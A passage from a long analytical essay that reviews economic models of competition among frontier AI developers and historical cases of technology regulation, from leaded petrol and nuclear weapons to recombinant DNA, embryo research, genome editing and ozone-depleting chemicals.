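Jones's limits may be too generous. He treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

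### The prize and the shared danger

An AI developer has reason to hurry both because it may win a prize by coming first and because it bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares these two incentives in a model where three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three.

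In one model, racing companies finish development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 4%. Removing the prize before the shared danger would eliminate more than 90% of this difference in risk. The share of the difference explained by the prize depends on the order of removal, and averages 65% over both orders.

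The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies in the model raced at that speed. His work shows how strong the incentive of the prize would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that the race will happen. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%, the prize's average share falls to 44%. If the probability is below about 12%, no amount of competition in the model reproduces the assumed speed.

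His comparison of policies is more useful. In his model, when one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would if a rule slowed every company. If a rule made every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety research but did not limit its speed, the risk would still be 54%. By this reasoning, the White House accord of September 2026 would leave the companies as eager to hurry as before, because it provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

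Gan also considers extreme openness, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results to themselves, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### When rivals hold back

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so they cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily. The firms face no danger while the more advanced one is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

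An example with round numbers shows when both firms would gain from restraint. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. If both slow down to match the safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year without any danger. Both earn more at the slower pace if the danger from racing is equivalent to a yearly disaster rate above 5%.

Each firm may be tempted to pull ahead of its rival. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing cannot last, because each firm would rather hold back even if its rival raced. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, so two firms that expect each other to race may stay in a race they would both prefer to avoid. Firms can sustain restraint without government enforcement, and faster safety research and more patient owners make this easier.

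Restraint is harder when firms cannot see what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that firms facing a high enough risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. If they cannot monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a longer delay between building a model and releasing it makes cheating more attractive, because a firm can gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

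This looks like the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. The results differ because their teams choose only once, so a leader can respond to a close rival only by cutting its own safety. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can hold back for as long as their rival does, but they need to know whether it is doing so. The assumption that firms can keep adjusting seems more realistic for AI companies, which release models every few months and watch one another closely. It would fit less well if one company expected its next model to give it a decisive lead.

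Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, describe the conditions for cooperation without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another, when all of them gain a lot from cooperating, and when all lose a lot if nobody does. Cooperation is also more likely if a company that cooperates alone loses little and a company that cheats gains little. Most of these conditions change a payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and several can be influenced. For example, outside inspection could build trust, and a fine could reduce the gain from cheating.

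They also question how much coming first is worth. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh the leader's. Commercial pressures may also favour safety, because customers avoid products they know are dangerous and victims can sue.

Askell and colleagues nevertheless think these pressures are weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and it may harm people who never bought it. Their paper therefore explains how competition could be compatible with safety, but does not show that it currently is.

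### When regulating a race helps

Even if a race makes developers less careful, regulation does not always improve matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers work faster, by a factor s, but may suffer a setback, with probability p, that costs them everything they have earned. (Here s stands for speed, not safety.)

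When the final prize is near and much larger than any earnings along the way, two calculations settle the matter. They are easiest to follow if unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the prize pays 1 per unit of time at the safe speed:

- Two safe developers get 0.5 each. Two unsafe ones get 0.75 each if they avoid a setback, or 0.75(1 − p) on average. Safety is better for the pair if p is above 33%. The general formula is p > 1 − 1/s.
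- An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. A developer equally likely to meet either kind therefore averages 0.25 if it is safe and 1.125(1 − p) if it is unsafe. Safety wins only if p is above 78%, or in general p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Regulation therefore helps when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, where developers would all do better if they were safe but competition makes them unsafe. Above 78%, they choose safety anyway. Below 33%, Han and colleagues argue, forcing everyone to be safe does harm because the benefits of speed are worth the risk. When the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more and safe strategies tend to win. In some of these cases, a government should encourage developers to take more risks.

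These conclusions depend on who suffers the setback. Han and colleagues first assume that only the unsafe developer does, and they report that the results also hold if all the developers in the race share the loss. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. If an accident mostly hurt the public, a 20% risk could be worth taking for the developers but unacceptable to everyone else. Regulation would then be justified at risks much lower than 33%.

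### People in a laboratory race

Researchers have rarely tested these models on people. In experiments with contests and tournaments, participants often take bigger risks when only the winner is paid or when they are unlikely to win, but few of those experiments resemble a long race to develop a technology.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played a company competing against one other company. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company further ahead at the end won 100 points.

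Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback, in which a company that won or tied for first place lost everything it had earned. For a player who was unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would average about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players in the two higher-risk groups therefore had a strong reason to prefer that both sides choose safely.

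Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would make fewer unsafe choices when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected each player's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. Players in all three groups often made unsafe choices.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that a rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player would do. Among players who were level with their rivals and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the idea that firms' restraint depends on whether their rivals show restraint.

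The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who had just played safe were less likely to switch to an unsafe choice if they were ahead, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Players who had just made an unsafe choice were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead.

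Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and that the patterns do not prove cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition on unsafe behaviour from that of the higher immediate reward. Participants played online for points, with nothing like a company's survival at stake and no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to.

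### The assumptions that matter most

The results depend most on the value of coming first. A company that could expect to keep its lead for years, or use it to shut out rivals, could gain a great deal by cutting corners on safety. It would gain less if rivals caught up within months and customers switched easily. Short leads make first place less valuable, but in *Racing to the Precipice* a small lead also forces the leader to be unsafe.

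The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe arises because a disaster would destroy both firms. It would do little to prevent harm that a company can survive, such as fraud by its users or the loss of other people's jobs. Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning is more relevant to that kind of harm, which gives companies little reason to slow down unless a law makes them pay for it.

Slowing a race makes it safer only if someone uses the extra time to improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan assumes that companies keep learning about safety while they hold back. He shows that if models in use posed a constant risk and training more capable ones posed none, slower development would only expose people to that risk for longer.

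Finally, in most of these models every developer has the same, correct estimate of the danger, but real AI companies disagree about it. A company that thinks the risk is negligible will race in almost any of the models, and its rivals must then decide whether to follow. The pace of development may therefore depend more on what the most optimistic serious competitor believes than on what the average developer believes.

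## Historical cases in which technology outran regulation

Mathematical models can show that competition might make developers careless, but not how long governments take to respond. People who think governments respond too late often cite leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and social media. Four dates help compare these cases: the first use of the technology, the first serious expert warning, the first binding rule, and effective control of the danger. The cause of each delay matters as much as its length, because a remedy for the profit motive may do nothing about rivalry between states.

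### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that limited the power of car engines. Other additives also worked, some of them better, but a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of fuel. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*).

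In October 1922, in the first warning about leaded petrol, the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that it could be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the matter had received serious thought but that there was "no actual experimental data". Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, according to *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's 1985 history of the controversy.

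GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 GM had won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive, asked for the right to approve the manuscripts as well. The bureau agreed, which gave the company a veto over government research on its own product.

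In late October 1924, lead poisoning killed five of the 49 people who worked in one part of a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and left 35 others with symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. Kovarik gives a higher count for Bayway and a total of at least 19 deaths at three companies' plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its finding that the danger to the public was "seemingly remote".

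The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, described the lead additive as an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Industry speakers also insisted that nothing else would prevent engine knock. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and an authority on lead, told them to look for a substitute. Company records support her. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to GM's head of research that petrol blended with benzene prevented knock as well as leaded petrol or better. Standard Oil was already selling such a blend around Baltimore and Washington.

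Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) notes that the Surgeon General wanted an answer by 1 January if possible. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for up to two years and others who had not. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General.

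Nobody acted on that advice. For the next 40 years, Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, and his laboratory produced most of the research. Kehoe held that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. His argument depended on ordinary people's lead levels being natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level. Patterson lost research funding, and oil industry figures on his university's board pressed his dean to dismiss him.

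In 1970, Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the government created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Before then, no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from environmental hazards, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009). Bridbord and Hanson drafted the rule on leaded petrol as young EPA officials. They recall that other departments fought it, that a lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job, and that the industry said as many as 50 refineries might fail. The EPA issued the rule on 6 December 1973, after an environmental group sued and a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. Only one small, old refinery closed, and its owners blamed the rule.

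Ethyl sued in turn and won before a panel of judges, but the full appeals court restored the rule in March 1976. It held that the act was precautionary and did not require the EPA to prove actual harm first. The ruling settled an argument from the 1920s, when Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, complained that the authorities would prohibit nothing until somebody proved that it "had killed a number of people". He wanted manufacturers to prove such a substance harmless before selling it.

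Profit explains most of the delay in removing lead from petrol, but it later helped to end that delay. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act's limits on other pollutants, and lead ruined the converters. GM, which had sold its share of the lead-additive maker Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, treats the converters as the reason lead was removed from petrol. Bridbord and Hanson argue that the health rule also covered fuel for older cars, and that it gave other countries a reason to act even if they did not require converters. Both probably mattered. The average gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and the legal limit from 1986 was 0.1 grams. Young children's average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

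Other countries followed slowly. New Zealand began its reductions in 1986, 14 years after the EPA's first moves, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. Drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol in 2002, and the last of those countries, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). UNEP estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The Nation (2000) estimated that leaded petrol exposed about 68 million young children in the United States to toxic amounts of lead between 1927 and 1987.

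### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

Profit had little to do with the development of the atomic bomb. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Leó Szilárd, who foresaw a weapon, tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their results secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews research suggesting that he had limited success at best. In 1944, before anyone had a working bomb, Niels Bohr, a leading physicist, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control, but neither took his advice.

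Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was one of them. He told the National Security Archive in an interview that he was already unhappy about the work in 1944 but stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut to the bomb. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. The introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

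Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. In his account, published by the Nuclear Museum, the most common answer was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to know whether their predictions were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers (Underwood, *Joseph Rotblat*, 2009). According to an article in *CERN Courier*, few people at the laboratory wondered whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and Japan was known to lack the means to build a bomb.

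J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gave the best-known statement of the case for curiosity. He told a government hearing on his security clearance in 1954 that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". People argue about what to do with it, he added, only after the technical success. He said this to explain why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and the dates make his remark weaker evidence than it sounds:

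- In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.
- In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer agreed that the United States should not start an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. An annex that he signed said that such a bomb "should never be produced", as he confirmed in testimony printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*.
- In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.
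- In early 1951 physicists at Los Alamos found a design that looked likely to work.
- In November 1952 the United States tested it.

Truman gave his order about a year before the design became "technically sweet", when nobody knew how to build the weapon. The physicist Hans Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there was "really no clear technical program" to follow in January 1950, and that later calculations undermined the optimism of the previous autumn. Luis Alvarez, a physicist who favoured the bomb, gave fear of the Soviet Union as his "overpowering reason". *Time* reported that he imagined Americans waking up to headlines about an explosion off the coast of Siberia.

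State orders and rivalry therefore explain why the hydrogen bomb project existed, though curiosity played a smaller but not trivial part. The order would have failed if physicists had not found a design, and Oppenheimer said his committee would have written a different report in 1949 if it had known what it learned by 1951. An attractive design won over some experts who might have kept objecting. However, Oppenheimer's testimony is not neutral evidence of this, because his accusers suspected disloyal motives behind his opposition to the bomb, and it helped him to say his doubts had been technical. A 1954 essay in Partisan Review, also called *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, reports that he had also tried to resign from the committee before he returned to advising on the programme.

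Governments were quick to control atomic energy at home. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly and set severe penalties for passing on atomic secrets. The same year, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Proposals like this would normally have seemed naive, but people took them seriously between about 1944 and 1951 because of the shock of the bomb.

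The plan failed. Hatz collects several causes from historians, including growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy, and American domestic politics. The Soviet government also saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, since the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would have had to give up building one. This suspicion was reasonable whether or not the Americans were sincere, because a rule that halts everyone's progress favours whoever is ahead.

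Britain, France and China had tested nuclear bombs by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty forbids other members from acquiring nuclear weapons but requires only that the five countries that already had them negotiate about disarmament. One explanation in Hatz's review is that the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred to keep the weapon from spreading further. Rivalry therefore delayed an agreement for two decades before it gave both sides a reason to sign one. Even so, the Soviet Union kept enlarging its arsenal until the mid-1980s.

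### Social media

The most important American law on social media came before the technology. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that ignored what users posted would have been safer. To remove this penalty for moderation, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the protection holds even if the service knew about the harmful post from a complaint.

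Facebook opened in 2004 and had a billion monthly users by 2012. When the company sold shares to the public that year, its founder's letter to investors included the motto "move fast and break things", as Chesterman (2025) recalls in *Silicon Sovereigns*. Facebook did not have to weigh the cost of a libel suit before publishing an accusation, as newspaper publishers did, so it could grow much faster than it could check what people posted. Section 230 still allowed some lawsuits, but it removed much of the pressure that courts would otherwise have put on the company while it was small.

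Facebook's own researchers found evidence of harm. According to a 2016 internal presentation, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020, 64% of the times people joined extremist groups on the site were due to its recommendation tools. In 2021 the newspaper published the company's internal research on Instagram, which it also owned. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that many teenagers reported benefits. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general, but the documents show that managers had evidence that legislators and parents lacked, much as Ethyl did.

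Germany passed a law in 2017 that required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. The European Union adopted its much broader Digital Services Act in 2022. The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including those from recommendation systems, and take steps to reduce them. The platforms must also pay for independent audits and can face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million on X, in December 2025. It is too early to say whether the act has made platforms safer.

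Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, attribute the absence of a comparable US law to half a century of shortcuts. They argue that "regulatory debt" builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones that suit a new technology. They adapt the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for hasty code that makes every later change harder.

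Ramzanali and Lenhart's main example is privacy. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended banning secret databases, letting people see and correct their records, and limiting organisations to using data for the purpose they collected it for. Congress wrote these principles into law in 1974, but only for federal agencies. Later it passed narrow laws, often after a scandal. In 1988, for instance, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When companies began to collect data online in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general power to police unfair or deceptive practices. The two see the same reliance on existing powers in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to new models. They want Congress to create an expert agency with power over safety testing, competition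 and data.

The history suggests that lawmakers could have kept up. The principles of 1973 became the basis of data protection laws around the world, so American legislators had a workable rule two decades before the commercial internet and chose not to apply it to companies. But the debt metaphor may overstate what regulation can achieve. Europe had general data protection law throughout Facebook's rise, and the company still grew enormous there. Even if Congress repealed Section 230, the First Amendment would limit what it could require of platforms.

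### How long the lags were

Each case had an early rule that was narrow or short-lived and a later one that was broader and lasted. The table gives the dates of both rules and the number of years from the technology's first use, and from the first serious warning, to the later rule.

| | Leaded petrol | Nuclear weapons | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1923 | 1945 | 2004 (Facebook) |
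| First serious warning | 1922 | 1944 | 2016 (inside Facebook) |
| First binding rule | 1924 (city and state bans) | 1946 (US law) | 2017 (Germany) |
| First broad, lasting rule | 1973 (United States) | 1968 (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 2022 (European Union) |
| Effective control | 1986 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | Partial | Not yet clear |
| Years from first use to the broad rule | 50 | 23 | 18 |
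| Years from first warning to the broad rule | 51 | 24 | 6 |
| Main cause of the delay | Profit, and industry control of research | Rivalry between states | Early legal immunity and rapid growth |

In all three cases, a government made a binding rule within two years of the warning, so the governance lag was short if it ends with the first such rule. But the early rules did not control the main danger. A reassuring federal report led New York to drop its ban, the American law of 1946 did not bind the Soviet Union, and the German law covered illegal posts but not the systems that recommended legal ones. The long delays came between the first rule and one with enough scope and political support to work.

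The shorter lag for social media is weak evidence that governments have become faster, because it depends heavily on dating the warning to 2016. Counting from early complaints about online bullying would give a longer lag, while waiting for scientific agreement about teenagers' mental health might mean that the European law came before the evidence.

### Whether the cases predict the course of AI

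These examples are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often governance fails. To estimate the chance that AI law will come too late, a historian would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out, including any that governments restrained in time. The failures are more useful for studying what causes delay.

The warnings about leaded petrol were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. Most public health experts at the 1925 conference did not support a ban, and chemists before the 1940s could not measure lead in small enough quantities to study its wider effects, as Mielke explains. Henderson correctly predicted that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He also told reporters that a single faulty car might cause poisoning and mania along Fifth Avenue,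 but the harm did not happen that way. Today's warnings about AI probably also include both good and poor predictions, and legislators have to act before they know which are which.

In a feature by the UN Environment Programme, its official Rob De Jong called leaded petrol a mistake "even if people may not have known it at the time". This is a fair defence of people who opposed a ban in 1925, but not of the officials who declined to run the experiments in 1922 or those who let the company control the research, because they knew that they did not know the risks. Delaying the first sale by a year would have done very little harm compared with what followed, although a one-year study might well have missed the slow damage to children.

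The technologies also differ in how visible their harm is. Lead injured children gradually, and Henderson thought that 999 doctors in 1,000 would fail to recognise the symptoms in someone who had inhaled it. The harm at Hiroshima was obvious, yet the main nuclear treaty still took 23 years. Visible harm may get a technology onto the agenda without settling who should give it up. AI could cause both kinds of harm. It is easy to notice when an AI model breaks into a company's computers, but a slow decline in the quality of people's judgement could be as hard to trace as the harm from lead.

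A technology with few makers can still be hard to govern. One company dominated the sale of lead additives in the United States, and it held off federal limits for half a century, partly because it could also dominate the research. Having few makers helps regulators more when they all need something scarce. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive to make and can be tracked. Frontier AI developers need huge numbers of advanced chips, and several scholars in Hatz's review propose controlling chips in a similar way.

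The nuclear analogy has limits. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the dangers. Training a leading model is also very expensive, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing, whereas a government that steals a bomb design still has years of work ahead. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of controlling the training of new models than the spread of models already published or stolen.

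AI also combines causes of delay that were largely separate in the earlier cases. Its developers expect large profits, as Ethyl did, and governments fear falling behind foreign rivals, as they did with the bomb. Chesterman writes that countries outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. Section 230 illustrates a different risk, that an early law could protect the industry and prove hard to repeal. A federal law that replaced US states' AI rules with weak ones might do the same.

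Ethyl denied the danger to the public for decades, whereas several heads of AI companies describe the dangers of their own products and ask for regulation. This favours AI governance because legislators can less easily claim ignorance, but it does not give governments their own evidence. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2022, so officials who want to know what the best models can do depend heavily on the companies that sell them. The 1926 committee faced a similar problem, and its proposal for continuing, independent research at public expense would be cheap to adopt for AI.

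## Historical cases in which governance held or caught up

A fair test of the claim also needs cases in which people restrained a technology. Five well-known examples are recombinant DNA, embryo research, heritable genome editing, ozone-depleting chemicals, and biological weapons. Like the failures, they are not a random sample, but each rule had gaps or broke down somewhere, which helps show what it depended on.

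### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumour virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, raised the worry that the altered DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg paused the work because he could not be sure that his staff were safe, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

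By the summer of 1973, researchers led by Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made *E. coli* carry and copy an added gene for antibiotic resistance. A year later Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signatories, so they were asking for a pause that would limit their own research.

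The National Library of Medicine calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists universally observed it. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

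The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory precaution, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. Riskier experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

No federal bill on recombinant DNA became law, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977. The NIH guidelines worked mainly because the agency paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its money. This left a gap for privately funded research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that critics raised this gap at a public hearing in 1976. At the same hearing, the biologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that the scientists helping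 to write the rules might seem to have an interest in them. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the material.

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how American and European scientists soon coordinated to relax the rules, which led to a revision in December 1978. The new guidelines suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, the reverse of what Yandell Henderson had wanted for leaded petrol. Over the next few years, the NIH exempted some types of experiment from review and decentralised the administration of the rest, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*.

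The relaxation of the rules followed several years of experience with altered bacteria, and nobody has traced an epidemic to such experiments since. This suggests that the industry was not simply freeing itself from oversight, though the scientists certainly had something to gain. The early caution also did little to hold back commercial development. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982.

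### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth in England to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Britain had no law governing IVF. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose one, and in 1984 its report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping research embryos alive for more than 14 days. At about that age a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee's members disagreed about how much protection an embryo deserves, but they could agree on a time limit because anyone could check it by counting days.

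In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. The threat of a ban gave scientists a strong reason to support regulation. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics until Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Anyone who keeps an embryo beyond the Act's 14-day limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

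The Act came 12 years after the first IVF birth, but it was early for the research it restricted. Nobody is known to have kept human embryos alive for close to 14 days until 2016, when two teams managed 12 or 13 days and then ended their experiments. The limit therefore restricted almost no research for its first 25 years. Support for it has weakened since it began to constrain researchers. The main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket objection to longer experiments in 2021, and Britain's regulator proposed a 28-day limit in 2024. The case is good evidence that legislators can agree on a limit before anyone gains by crossing it, but poorer evidence that such a limit lasts.

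### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. Many countries banned such changes before anyone could make them reliably, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR made them much easier from 2012. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed national policies and found that, of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it.

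Scientists also tried to repeat what had worked in the 1970s. *Trust in Science*, from 2017, notes that both debates began with informal discussions among peers, followed by a published call for a ban and then a large conference. Enforcement differed, however. Chinese rules from 2003 forbade reproductive use of edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent a father from passing it on. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. He left prison in 2022 and returned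 to research that year.

The prohibition failed to stop a determined researcher, and outsiders learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. It has held much better against everyone else. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses human genetic modification as an example of a valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even though it might make them more competitive. They did not have to sign an agreement with one another to hold back.

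It is unclear, though, how tempting heritable editing has been. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and nobody knows how to edit an embryo safely for a complex trait such as intelligence. But investors have started to take an interest. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe, a few months after three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

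### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978.

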